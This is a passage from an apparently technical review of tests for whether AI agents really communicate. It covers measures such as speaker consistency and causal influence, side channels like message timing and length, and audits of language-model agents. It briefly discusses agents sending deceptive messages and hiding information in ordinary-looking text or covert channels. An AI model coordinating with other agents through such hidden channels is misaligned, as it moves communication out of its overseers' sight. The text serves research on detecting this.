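where $\pi(o,m)$ is the listener's policy when it observes $o$ and receives $m$, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros that stands for no message. The distance compares the courses of events that the listener's behaviour would be expected to produce in the two cases.

Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions are very loose. A robot that reacts slightly to one symbol in a thousand counts as listening, so it is more useful to ask how much an agent signals or listens.

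*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) defines a receiver as listening "with sensitivity $s$" if its response to the message it got differs from its response to at least $s$ other messages. This test is more demanding than a comparison with silence alone. It is also more reliable, because a network that has never received the all-zero message used to represent silence may react to it only because it is unfamiliar.

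The other refinement concerns what a message depends on. If $V$ is everything the sender has observed and done so far, its message signals a part $W$ of that history when

$$P(m \mid V) \neq P(m \mid V \setminus W)$$

$W$ must still help to predict the message once everything else is known. Suppose robot A posts "busy" whenever corridor 4 is full, which tends to happen when a lorry is at the loading ramp. The message is correlated with the lorry's presence, but knowing about the lorry doesn't help to predict the message once the state of the corridor is known. The message therefore signals only the state of the corridor.

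### Measures based on observation

The most common evidence that agents communicate is a gain in reward. In a referential game this is enough, because the agents can beat chance only by communicating. A gain is harder to interpret when agents also move around and act. If agents trained with one method earn more than agents trained with another, they may simply have learned to act better.

Switching the channel off after training and looking for a drop in reward is also risky. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so a team may do badly without messages even if the messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one team from scratch with the channel and another without it. Lazaridou and Baroni caution that even then, the extra network capacity from the channel may help the agents learn without any communication. A channel that delivers only random messages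 is a better comparison, because it keeps the networks the same size.

Speaker consistency (SC) is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, such as a robot's announcement of a turn and the turn itself. Researchers estimate the probabilities by counting how often each message and action occur together over many games. The calculation leaves out the receiver, so SC can be high even when nobody reads the messages. It can also be zero when the messages are informative, for example if a robot reports something it saw a minute ago that doesn't affect its next move.

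Raw SC values are hard to compare between channels, because larger vocabularies and more possible actions allow more mutual information. *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (2020) therefore divides SC by the average entropy (a measure of variety) of the messages and actions. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) also normalises SC, so that scores stay comparable when agents choose between messages of different sizes, but neither version takes the receiver into account.

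Context independence (CI) checks whether each concept has its own symbol. For each concept $c$ in a set $C$, one finds the symbol $m^c$ that most strongly indicates it, and then calculates

$$CI = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c} p(m^c \mid c)\, p(c \mid m^c)$$

Suppose a robot uses symbol 1 for "open" and uses symbols 2 and 3 equally often for "blocked". "Open" contributes $1 \times 1$ and "blocked" contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1$, so CI is 0.75. The code is perfectly clear, and only the synonym keeps the score below 1. The researcher also has to supply a list of concepts to compute CI, and like SC, it does not measure anything about the receiver.

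Some papers report the entropy of the messages alone,

$$H = -\sum_m p(m \mid o)\log p(m \mid o)$$

and read a low value as a sign that the sender consistently uses the same message for the same input. But an agent that sends the same symbol whatever it sees has an entropy of zero. Lowe and colleagues conclude that entropy measures neither signalling nor listening.

Instantaneous coordination (IC) does include the receiver. It uses the same calculation as SC but pairs one agent's message with the other agent's next action. The trouble comes from adding up the pairs over all games, as an example adapted from Lowe and colleagues shows. A always announces truthfully whether it will choose action 1 or 2, and it chooses each half the time. In half of the games B earns more by matching A, and in the other half by doing the opposite. B knows which kind of game it is in and always makes the best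 reply:

| | B's reply to "1" | B's reply to "2" | Information within these games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that reward matching | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Games that reward differing | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| All games together | 1 or 2, equally often | 1 or 2, equally often | 0 bits |

B uses every message, but IC is still zero. Averaging over time can also hide listening. Jaques and colleagues measured IC in their apple-gathering games and found high values among agents trained with an influence bonus only at moments when influence was at or above its average. Influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of time steps.

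IC can also be high when nobody listens. Suppose A and B both have rain sensors, and in wet weather A posts "rain" and B slows down. A's messages predict B's speed perfectly even if B's radio is broken. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received, and treated high accuracy as evidence of listening. The same objection applies, because nearby agents in the paper's hunting game could see the same prey. The paper's better evidence is that agents with messages earned far more reward than agents without them.

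### Changing the message and watching the receiver

Causal influence of communication (CIC) replaces the message while everything else the receiver observes stays the same. Lowe and colleagues developed it at the same time as Jaques and colleagues worked on a similar quantity as a training bonus. In the simplest version, which looks only at the receiver's next action, the algorithm runs as follows:

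1. Set the total to zero and repeat the steps below for $T$ test games.
2. Generate a new game and give both agents their observations, $o_1$ for the receiver and $o_2$ for the sender.
3. For each possible message $m_j$, read off the probability $p(m_j) = \pi_2(m_j \mid o_2)$ that the sender would send it.
4. Feed $m_j$ to the receiver, whether or not the sender would have chosen it, and read off the probability of each action, $p(a \mid m_j) = \pi_1(a \mid o_1, m_j)$.
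5. Multiply the two to get the joint probability $p(a, m_j) = p(a \mid m_j)\,p(m_j)$.
6. Add up the joint probabilities over all messages to get $p(a)$, the receiver's average behaviour in this game.
7. Add the game's mutual information, divided by $T$, to the total:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} p(m_j) \sum_{a} p(a \mid m_j)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid m_j)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose A is equally likely to send either of two messages, and B turns left with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. CIC is then about 0.37 nats, the unit for information measured with natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If B ignores the message, $p(a \mid m_j)$ equals $p(a)$, so every logarithm is zero and CIC is zero. Because the algorithm calculates the information within each game before averaging, B's responses no longer cancel out when they flip from one game to the next.

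CIC can also underestimate how much the listener is influenced, because step 3 of the algorithm weights each message by how likely the sender is to send it. If A sends the first message 99% of the time, CIC falls from 0.37 to about 0.02 nats, although B would react to each message just as before. In the example where IC failed, CIC will also be zero if the payoffs fully determine A's choice, because A would then only ever send one message in each game. An experimenter who wants to know how B would react to an unexpected message, such as a lie from a usually honest agent, should weight all messages equally.

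The one-step version also misses delayed effects, such as a warning that B stores and acts on later. For longer tasks, Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages and following the receiver's behaviour for several steps, but they did not test this.

### An experiment with messages that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues' agents played matrix games, in which a table gives each player's reward for every combination of actions. The agents could choose from 4 symbols in games with two actions per player, 6 in games with four, and 10 in games with eight. Before each game, one agent sent a symbol without losing any reward, and the other saw it and replied with its own. Both then acted at the same time. Each agent could see both players' rewards.

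When the agents played with the same payoff table in every game, they learned fixed actions or, if their interests were opposed, cycled between actions. Their messages carried almost no information. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for every game to give each agent more reason to be uncertain about what the other would do.

Now the agents appeared to communicate. In the two-action games, SC was 0.202 nats, compared with 0.001 for random messages. An agent choosing between two equally likely actions would score about the same if it announced its choice beforehand and was right 80% of the time. CI was higher and entropy lower than for random messages. Plots of the agents' behaviour showed one agent clearly signalling its next action.

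Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents with scrambled messages. Each agent still chose a symbol, but its partner received a different one, drawn at random. Nothing an agent sent could affect its partner, and SC hardly changed:

| SC, in nats | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
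| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling made no clear difference to reward either. In two-action games the average was 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones, and the margins of error were several times larger than the gap.

CIC pointed the same way, but the published values appear to include a constant offset for each size of game. A message without any effect should give zero, but the lowest values for the three sizes were 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available symbols. Averaging over the messages in step 6 of the algorithm, instead of summing as specified, would add exactly this amount to every result, though the paper does not explain the offset. Only the amount above the logarithm is therefore informative. On average it was 0.022 nats with two actions, 0.005 with four,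 and zero to three decimal places with eight.

CIC was within 2% of its floor in 89.3% of the two-action games, but a receiver can meet that criterion and still respond to messages. Two per cent of the floor is 0.028 nats. If two messages are equally likely, a receiver can stay within that margin while its probability of turning left rises from 38% after one message to 62% after the other.

Agents in random two-action games also seldom have a reason to communicate. In half of these games, B's best action is the same whatever A does, and the same holds for A, so both agents need to know what the other will do in only a quarter of games. In half of that quarter, one agent wants the actions to match and the other wants them to differ, so an honest announcement would hurt the speaker. An honest announcement would help both agents coordinate in only the remaining eighth of games. A figure of 89.3%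 could therefore come from agents that listen only when it is worthwhile.

The larger games are better evidence. With four actions, only one game in 64 gives an agent the same best action whatever its partner does, and with eight actions almost none do. The agents therefore had more reason to listen, yet CIC was within 2% of its floor in 97.9% of the four-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

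### Why the messages predicted the actions

Each agent had one network with two outputs, one for its action and one for its message. For the agent to choose an action, the last shared layer has to separate situations that call for different actions. The message is computed from the same layer, so it tends to differ between those situations too.

In a minimal case, the shared layer produces a single number $h$, which is positive when the agent will turn left and negative when it will turn right. The message output gives each symbol $k$ a score $w_k h$ and sends the symbol with the highest score. If the weights $w_k$ are random, it sends the symbol with the largest weight whenever $h$ is positive and the one with the smallest weight whenever $h$ is negative. The messages then reveal the action perfectly, although no training has shaped them.

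Two rows in the table support this explanation. SC stayed high when the researchers left the message output untrained, and it fell sharply when they gave messages their own network. Lowe and colleagues say that SC disappeared completely with the separate network, but in the four-action games it was still 0.124, about a quarter of its normal value. One possible reason is that both networks were given the same payoffs, so their outputs could still be related.

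The pattern held when Lowe and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and with agents that remembered the last five rounds instead of playing single, unconnected games. In the two-action games, SC was 0.169 with real messages, 0.195 with scrambled ones and 0.016 with separate networks.

Accidental signals could still have been useful, since they predicted what the partner would do. To find out why the agents ignored them, the researchers trained additional networks, called probes, to predict an agent's action from the information its partner had. The probes did about as well without the message as with it. Both agents could see both sets of payoffs, so the message added almost nothing the receiver could not already work out.

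Lowe and colleagues expect that this failure could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, as they do in many designs, but they do not claim that it is common. In Li and colleagues' agents, for example, the part of the network that chose the action received the scores from which the agent picked its own message. Their signalling test predicted an agent's actions from the messages it sent, so it would probably have given a good result even if no other agent had used those messages.

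### What each measure can establish

The table gives Lowe and colleagues' assessment of the measures. A measure is sufficient if a positive result proves that signalling or listening is present, and necessary if signalling or listening always produces a positive result.

| Measure | Signalling: sufficient? | Signalling: necessary? | Listening: sufficient? | Listening: necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
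| Reward gain from adding a channel | yes | no | yes | no |
| Speaker consistency | yes | no | no | no |
| Context independence | yes | no | no | no |
| Message entropy | no | no | no | no |
| Instantaneous coordination | no | no | yes | no |
| CIC | no | no | yes | yes |

Agents can communicate without gaining reward, because a convention such as keeping to the right may work equally well. Causal influence of communication (CIC) doesn't prove signalling, because a receiver can react to meaningless symbols. For example, two robots might agree that A goes first whenever a random symbol is even. This helps both robots, although the symbol carries no information about either of them.

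Two of the entries are too strong. The robots with rain sensors show that IC can be positive without any listening, so IC is sufficient for listening only if the sender and receiver have no common source of information. CIC is necessary for listening only if the sender has some chance of sending more than one message in the situations tested.

Lowe and colleagues also looked at the weights that connect incoming messages to the rest of the receiver's network. If these are all zero, the receiver cannot be listening, but large weights do not prove that it is. In the matrix games, the message weights were about as large as the weights for the payoffs, which the agents clearly did use.

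None of these measures can detect deception by itself. Suppose B has learned from honest robots that "blocked" means blocked, and it avoids a corridor whenever it gets that message. A then starts posting "blocked" for open corridors and "open" for blocked ones. If the two kinds of corridor are equally common, A's posts carry exactly as much information about the corridors as before, just as the robot that always announced the wrong direction was perfectly informative. CIC also stays as high as before, because B believes the false messages and acts on them as it did on the honest ones.

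To tell whether agent A lied when it sent "blocked", an experimenter must also know what "blocked" had come to mean and what A had seen, as Blumenkamp and Prorok did when they decoded their selfish agent's messages. A listening test can still rule out deception. If no message changes what agent B believes or does, now or later, A may have lied but has not deceived B.

### Tests for language-model agents

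Language models often write to each other without being told to. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) put models in groups of five and told them only that a message board was available. Stronger models tended to post more. A count of posts doesn't show that they were informative or that anyone used them, and the study treats their effect on performance as a separate question.

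*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio et al., 2026) tested whether receivers respond to messages that have no agreed meaning. Pairs of agents played four standard games of cooperation and conflict, including the prisoner's dilemma. Before acting, each agent sent ten numbers. The prompt asked for a message to the other player in one condition and for random numbers in another. In a third, a computer program supplied random numbers instead. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

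The researchers calculated the mutual information between the most frequent number in a message and the receiver's action, then randomly reassigned messages between runs to see how large this value would be by chance. They did this separately for each combination of model, game and prompted personalities. In single-round games, 21 of 60 combinations showed a significant link when the agents wrote messages, and 23 of 57 did when the agents had only been asked for random numbers. With the program's numbers, 0 of 53 did. Chance alone would produce about three in each group.

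The payoffs were fixed within each combination, so they could not make the agents' actions vary, as changing payoffs did in Lowe and colleagues' games. But the first agent's plan could still have influenced both its own action and the second agent's message, because the second agent read the first agent's numbers before writing its own. If the first agent wrote a row of 3s because it planned to cooperate, and the second copied them, the second agent's message would predict the first agent's action even if the first agent ignored it. Buscemi and colleagues describe their result as a statistical dependence, and it shows no more than that. Replacing the second agent's message just before the first agent acts would show whether the message affects the action.

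Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, intervened in this way. They studied agents that pass on numbers from a model's internal computation instead of text, and adapted the signalling, listening and CIC measures to these messages. They mainly compared the sender's real message about a question with a message of similar length from the same sender about a different question. Unlike zeros or noise, the second message looks normal to the receiver, but it is about the wrong problem.

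This splits the effect of a channel on accuracy into two parts. One part remains when the message is about another question, and the other comes from content about the right question. For two sizes of the Qwen3 model on two sets of mathematics problems, the effects in percentage points were:

| Problems and model | Total effect | Effect of a message about another question | Added by the right content |
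|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, smaller model | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, larger model | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, smaller model | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, larger model | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, an irrelevant message lowered the receiver's score by about six points and the right content restored most of that loss, which is why the channel seems to have almost no effect overall. The drop also directly measures the harm a useless message can do, which is relevant to spam. In the last row, most of a ten-point gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem, so the gain is poor evidence that the receiver used what the sender had worked out.

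Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write a message to itself with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, the smaller model did no worse with its own message than with the sender's, so the useful content did not have to come from another agent. Large changes in the receiver's predictions did not reliably coincide with better answers, so a high listening score is weak evidence that listening helped.

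The samples were small. The larger model's MATH-500 result comes from a single run on 40 problems, so a ten-point gain means four more problems solved. The uncertainty range for the last figure in the table includes zero.

Messages can also look useful when a researcher picks the better of two answers in hindsight. Suppose a receiver answers each question once with a message and once without, and the researcher counts the question as solved if either answer is right. The second attempt will sometimes succeed by luck. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) measured this effect by giving receivers either a message about a different question or no message but the answer options in a different order. These changes gave no information about the right answer, but they reproduced a median of 76% of the apparent gain from real messages. The paper warns against reading the other 24% as the value of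 the content, because the real and irrelevant messages did not change the answers to the same questions.

A receiver can also fail to use a message that contains everything it needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates information lost when the sender writes its message from information the receiver gets but does not use properly. In its controlled tasks, language models sometimes had trouble using even complete messages. A weak result after an honest message may therefore come from the receiver, in which case improving the sender would not fix it.

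A more specific test is to change one fact in the message and predict how the answer should change. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a task in which one agent asks for an entry in a table that only a second agent can see, and the second agent sends back the code stored there. The experimenters replace the code in the table, leave the first agent's own information unchanged, and check whether its answer follows the new code. An irrelevant message might change the first agent's answer by disturbing it, but would be unlikely to produce the new code repeatedly.

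## Testing what the messages are about and ruling out side channels

Suppose robot A posts "7 7 2" whenever the floor ahead is wet, and robot B then slows down. B may be responding to the symbols, or it may have seen A brake or noticed that A posts later than usual on wet floors. If B does respond to the symbols, "7 7 2" could mean "wet floor", "slow down" or "my camera image is darker than usual". Experimenters therefore need different experiments to test whether the content of the message matters, what it refers to, and whether information reaches B through a side channel, which is any route other than the apparent content.

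### Agents that could also communicate about noise

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) studied what the symbols refer to in the referential game with the dog and the car. The experiment used 100 photographs of each of 463 kinds of object. A network already trained to recognise objects turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, so the agents had good information about the kinds of object from the start. The sender saw two pictures of different kinds of object and sent one of 100 symbols to identify the target.

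In one version of the game, both agents saw the same two pictures. In the other, the receiver saw different pictures of the same kinds of object. If the sender's target was a beaver, the receiver had to pick out another beaver. This should have discouraged the agents from relying on details of a particular image. The researchers trained each version from 100 random starting points.

They then tested the trained agents on random numbers in place of pictures. The table gives the share of correct choices for the best run of each version, where guessing would give 50%:

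| Trained on | Tested on same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained on different pictures did slightly better on noise than on new examples of their own task. Words for objects such as beavers and bayonets would not help with noise, so the agents were probably comparing low-level features of the two inputs. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that this strategy might need only two symbols, such as one for "the target is brighter in this patch" and one for "the target is darker".

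The agents' internal representations also came to reflect the kinds of object in the pictures less closely. Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar each pair of pictures was in the sender's network, the receiver's network and the original input, then correlated these similarities. In successful runs where both agents saw the same pictures, the correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98, but each agent's correlation with the input was only 0.33. Two pictures of avocados that were similar in the input became very different in the sender's network, while pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone became nearly identical.

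The noise test shows that the code works without concepts, but the code may still contain information about them. In the game with different pictures, the receiver never saw the sender's image, so the 83% must come from something shared by pictures of the same kind of object. Only 19 of that version's 100 runs succeeded.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also drew 1,000 pairs of noise inputs and swapped which of the two was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs, which they took as a sign that the sender compared the two inputs instead of describing the target. This is weak evidence, because a sender that described each target separately and used its 100 symbols about equally often would also change its symbol about 99% of the time. A better test would keep the target and replace the other input. The symbol should then stay the same if it describes only the target.

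### Changing the training changes what the symbols mean

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) repeated the noise test with agents that learned to see and to communicate at the same time. The receiver had to find the target among 128 pictures, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. Some agents saw identical copies of the target, while others saw versions that the researchers had randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred, so the sender's copy differed from the receiver's.

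| Training | New photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, separate visual networks | 91.2% | 43.4% |
| Identical copies, shared visual network | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| Altered copies, separate visual networks | 81.5% | 0.8% |
| Altered copies, shared visual network | 82.2% | 0.8% |

The agents that scored best on photographs were the ones that could also communicate about noise. Comparing success rates alone would have favored the codes that were harder to interpret.

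Dessì and colleagues also compared the symbols with the photographs' labels, because failing to communicate about noise does not prove that agents' symbols stand for objects. The mutual information between symbols and labels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.58 for agents trained on altered copies with separate visual networks and 0.50 for the corresponding agents trained on identical copies. The second pair could communicate about noise even though its symbols were clearly related to kinds of object. With identical copies and a shared visual network, the relation was no stronger than chance.

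Even the more interpretable symbols did not match English words. One seemed to stand for birds on branches, another for dogs indoors and another for things that glow in the dark. If an experimenter labels a symbol "dog" because it often appears with dogs, a sender that uses it for a cat on a sofa may seem to be lying even though it is following the code.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, explain why these games allow such odd codes. They call a code semantically consistent if inputs that get the same message are, on average, more alike than inputs in general. If $X$ is the input and $m$ the message, this means

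$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid m)\big] < \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

Suppose there are four equally likely pictures that differ only in brightness, from 1 to 4. The variance in brightness across all four is 1.25. If a sender uses symbol A for 1 and 2 and symbol B for 3 and 4, the average variance within each symbol is 0.25, so its code is consistent. If it uses A for 1 and 4 and B for 2 and 3, the average is still 1.25, so the code is not consistent.

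With either code, the receiver can pick the target out of two pictures 75% of the time if the other picture is drawn at random. The two pictures share a symbol half the time, and the receiver then has to guess. But if it has to reproduce the brightness from the symbol alone, its best answer is the average brightness for that symbol, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25 with the first code and 1.25 with the second.

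Ben Zion and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under mild assumptions, the best codes for reproducing an input are always consistent, while a code can be optimal for picking a target even if it groups inputs arbitrarily. The proof assumes the receiver can respond to messages in any way. Real networks may find arbitrary groupings hard to learn, so the theorem shows that such groupings can be optimal for picking a target, not that they will appear. Experimenters who want to interpret a code before testing for deception would still do better to train the agents to reproduce the input.

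### Other routes to the receiver

Knowing what the symbols mean does not show that the receiver got its information from them. The table lists the main alternatives and a control for each:

| Route | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Visible actions | B sees A brake | Hide A from B, or show B movements that A made in another episode |
| Timing | A posts early if the left dock is free and late if the right one is | Deliver all messages at fixed times, or use the delays from other episodes |
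| Length and number of messages | A writes more when a corridor is blocked | Pad messages to one length and fix the number of turns |
| Shared randomness | A and B both go left when a public random number is even | Give each agent its own random numbers |
| Task cues | B can work out the answer from its own sensors | Train B without the channel and see how well it does |

Several side channels have appeared in experiments. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that exchanged information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, whatever their messages contained. This happened in Cao and colleagues' negotiation game and in a game where one agent had a fruit and the other had to find the better of two tools for it. They also describe agents in a simulated world that began to point, guide and push one another when they had no channel for messages. Message length can be a side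 channel too. If a sender uses its longest messages for its most frequent inputs, the receiver can infer from length alone whether an input is common or rare.

Agents can use messages as shared randomness, like a public coin toss, which makes their actions correlate without conveying any information about what either agent has seen. Lowe and colleagues checked for this in their matrix games by generating the messages at random. The agents' actions did not follow the random symbols, so the agents were not using them this way.

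Task cues can account for most of a team's success. In one experiment in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, two agents answered science questions with eight options each. Each question depended on two facts, and each agent had one of them. Guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. The receiver got 72.6% right without any message and 80.8% right with messages, so the channel added only 8.2 points.

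Some games rule out visible actions by design. In the referential game, the sender can only send a symbol, and the receiver can only choose a picture. Lowe and colleagues call such games non-situated. Bouchacourt and Baroni's version also limited the sender to one symbol, so it could not vary the message length or the number of turns. The receiver saw the pictures in random order, so their position carried no information.

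This makes the referential game good for studying codes, but a poor guide to agents that also drive, buy or edit files. Once agents can act, an experimenter has to check separately whether they are signalling through their actions. If the game allows several turns, agents can also once again signal through the number of turns, even if they can only talk.

### Finding an unknown channel

A list of controls only covers routes that someone has thought of. The method in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* can help find other routes. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues designed it for agents that have to find a channel before they can use it.

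In their maze, a sender and a receiver are in separate rooms. The receiver has to choose between two exits, and only the sender knows which is correct. The right exit earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 0.5, so guessing earns 0.25 on average. The sender has two special actions, "hint up" and "hint down", which only have an effect if both agents are in working phone booths.

The method measures the mutual information between the sender's action $A$ and the receiver's next observation $O$:

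$$I(A;O) = H(A) + H(O) - H(A,O)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, measured in bits. Suppose the sender chooses each hint half the time. In a perfect booth, the receiver sees which hint the sender chose, so all three entropies are 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 bit. Outside the booths, the receiver sees the same thing whatever the sender does, so $H(O)$ is 0, $H(A,O)$ is 1, and the mutual information is 0. If a noisy booth loses half of the messages, $H(O)$ is 1.5 and $H(A,O)$ is 2, so the mutual information is 0.5 bits.

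Lo and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching places where this number was high, and trained them to use the hints there. The sender learned to reach the booth in the fewest possible steps, and the agents then learned a code for the exits and earned much more than 0.25. Agents trained with five other methods, including the influence bonus, never found the booth and ended up guessing. When the researchers removed the mutual information from their own method, their agents also ended up guessing.

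The number also showed which channel was best. In a maze with a perfect booth, a noisy booth and a booth that reduced the reward when used, the sender learned to go to the perfect one. When the researchers instead gave a fixed bonus for reaching a booth, the sender kept going to the noisy one because it was closer.

An auditor could use the same calculation on a team that already exists. In each situation, the auditor would try every action available to A, keep everything else the same, and record what B observes next. If B's observations change, A has a possible channel to B, even if nobody designed it. In the warehouse, this might reveal that B can see A's headlights reflected on a wall.

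A positive value shows only that information can get through, not that either agent uses it. The calculation also requires a simulator that the auditor can repeatedly reset to the same state. Because it covers only one step ahead, it would miss a mark that A leaves on a shelf for B to find an hour later. It would also miss shared randomness, which does not pass from A to B.

### Why blank messages mislead

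The most obvious test of a channel is to replace every message with zeros and see whether performance drops, but Lowe and colleagues warn that the drop may come only from the unfamiliar input.

A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose A always sends one of two symbols. Let $m_1$ be 1 if A sends the first and 0 otherwise, and let $m_2$ be the same for the second. B drives on whenever this score is positive:

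$$2(m_1 + m_2) - 1$$

One of the symbols is always present, so the score is always 1 and B drives on whichever symbol A sends. If an experimenter blanks the message, the score falls to −1 and B stops, which would wrongly suggest that B depends on what A tells it. Swapping one symbol for the other would show that it does not.

Swapped messages avoid this problem, but they are not neutral either. On the science questions in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, a message about a different question lowered the receiver's accuracy from 72.6% with no message to 46.8%. The 34-point gap between the right and wrong messages shows that content matters, but it is about four times the channel's benefit over no message, because most of it is harm from wrong information.

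The choice of replacement also affects what a swap can show. *LatBridge* (2026) describes a test for language models that exchange internal states instead of text. The experimenters replaced some or all of a message with material of the same length from another problem of the same type, so neither the general topic nor the length could explain a difference in accuracy. One family of receiving models clearly used details of the particular problem. As the replaced share of the message rose from none to all, their average accuracy fell from 22.7% to 0.4% on mathematics problems and from 30.4% to 7.5% on household tasks in a simulated environment.

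A comparison with agents trained without the channel is still the better way to measure how much the channel helps, because those agents have had the chance to learn other ways to do the task.

### A worked audit

Suppose A can see which of two docks is free, and B has to choose one. B also has a microphone, which gives it a weak clue. All figures in this example are invented:

| Condition | Share of episodes in which B picks the free dock |
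|---|---|
| Trained without a channel | 0.60 |
| Trained and tested with the channel | 0.80 |
| Contents swapped between episodes | 0.79 |
| Contents swapped and timing randomised | 0.61 |
| Blank messages at test time | 0.55 |

B performs 20 points better when trained with the channel than without it. The information is in the timing of A's messages. B's performance hardly changes when it gets the contents of messages from other episodes at the usual times, but almost the whole benefit disappears when the times also come from other episodes. A may, for example, have learned to post early when the left dock is free and late when the right one is. Blank messages lower B's performance by 25 points, so someone who ran only that test might wrongly conclude that B reads A's messages.

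The blank-message result is below 0.60, even though B still has its microphone. The unfamiliar input probably disrupted B's use of its own clue, so this condition does not measure the value of the messages.

With 1,000 episodes in each condition, the standard error of a difference between two of these shares is about 0.02. The drop from 0.79 to 0.61 is about nine times that, but the drop from 0.80 to 0.79 could easily be chance. The audit therefore shows only that the contents have little or no effect while the timing is intact.

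The auditor should also test real contents with randomised timing, because the contents might still serve as a backup. If B scores well, it can use the contents when the timing is no help. A poor score is harder to interpret, because messages may have arrived too late to use. In the table look-up task in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, for example, the pair succeeded every time when they could exchange messages at two points. They succeeded only 10.8% of the time when they exchanged them once, at the end, because the request arrived too late for a reply. Timing mattered there because the agents needed the contents early, but it was not itself a signal.

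### Tests for messages in ordinary language

Text is easier to read than invented symbols, but a sentence that seems clear can still affect the receiver through its length, tone or timing. The same controls work for text with some changes.

One test is to have another model paraphrase each message before it arrives. If agent A writes "the left dock is free" and agent B receives "you can use the dock on the left", B should behave the same way if it relies on the meaning. A drop in performance suggests that something in the wording mattered, but it could also mean that the paraphrase lost a detail, so the experimenter should check that each paraphrase preserves the facts. Paraphrasing does not remove information carried by the timing of messages, and it may preserve differences in their length. Agents can also deliberately hide information in messages that look ordinary, so checking only the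 apparent meaning is not enough.

When an experimenter swaps text between runs, a message with the wrong names or prices may look out of place. B might ignore it for that reason, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that B ignores A's messages in general. The replacement should therefore come from a similar task and be about the same length. Changing a single fact, as in the table look-up task, avoids this problem. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* did this with a small model. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%. In the other 16.5% of cases, it changed to an answer that didn't match the new fact, so counting every changed answer would have overstated how well the facts got through.

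Withholding a message from a language model is less artificial than feeding zeros to a small network, since people often get no reply. But an agent may lose time waiting for the report or asking for it again. It helps to include a condition with an uninformative message, such as "nothing to report", as long as that is true. Otherwise the control itself gives the receiver false information.

Zhang and Emu also recommend checking the test itself by replacing a message with an exact copy, for which the measured effect has to be zero. They averaged the results of four replacement messages for each question so that one unusual replacement would count for less. When they found no clear effect, they did not conclude that there was none. They would have accepted that an effect was negligible only if its whole range of uncertainty lay within one percentage point of zero, and none of the main comparisons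 met that standard.

None of these tests can show whether a message is true, so the experimenter also has to record what the sender had read before writing it. The experimenter should use this record to count unsupported claims separately from lies and honest errors. For example, a hotel's agent makes an unsupported claim if it writes "only one room left" without checking its database.

The experimenter can then change the private information and run the sender again. If the hotel's agent writes "only one room left" whether there are 12 rooms, three or one, its message does not depend on the number of rooms. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the fact to see whether the message changes, then changing the message to see whether the receiver's behaviour changes.

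### Coordination without messages

Correlations in the logs of language-model agents are especially hard to interpret, because agents that run on the same model tend to act alike. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied groups of agents that could not send messages. In the main experiment, ten agents each chose a number from 0 to 50, and the sum had to match a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. They did not know each other's guesses or the size of the group.

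The prompts told every agent to start from the middle of the range. If the agents all react to "too high" in the same way, the sum overshoots in the other direction, so they have to behave differently from each other to succeed. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts: a plain one, one that gave each agent a personality, and one that also told it to think about what the others might do. The groups showed statistical signs of coordination, particularly with the last prompt, where the agents took on more distinct roles. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

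Shared feedback and similar instructions can therefore link agents' behaviour even when the agents don't communicate. An experimenter who finds such a link in a group with a communication channel needs to know how strong it would have been without the channel. Riedl used several controls that would also suit a study of messages.

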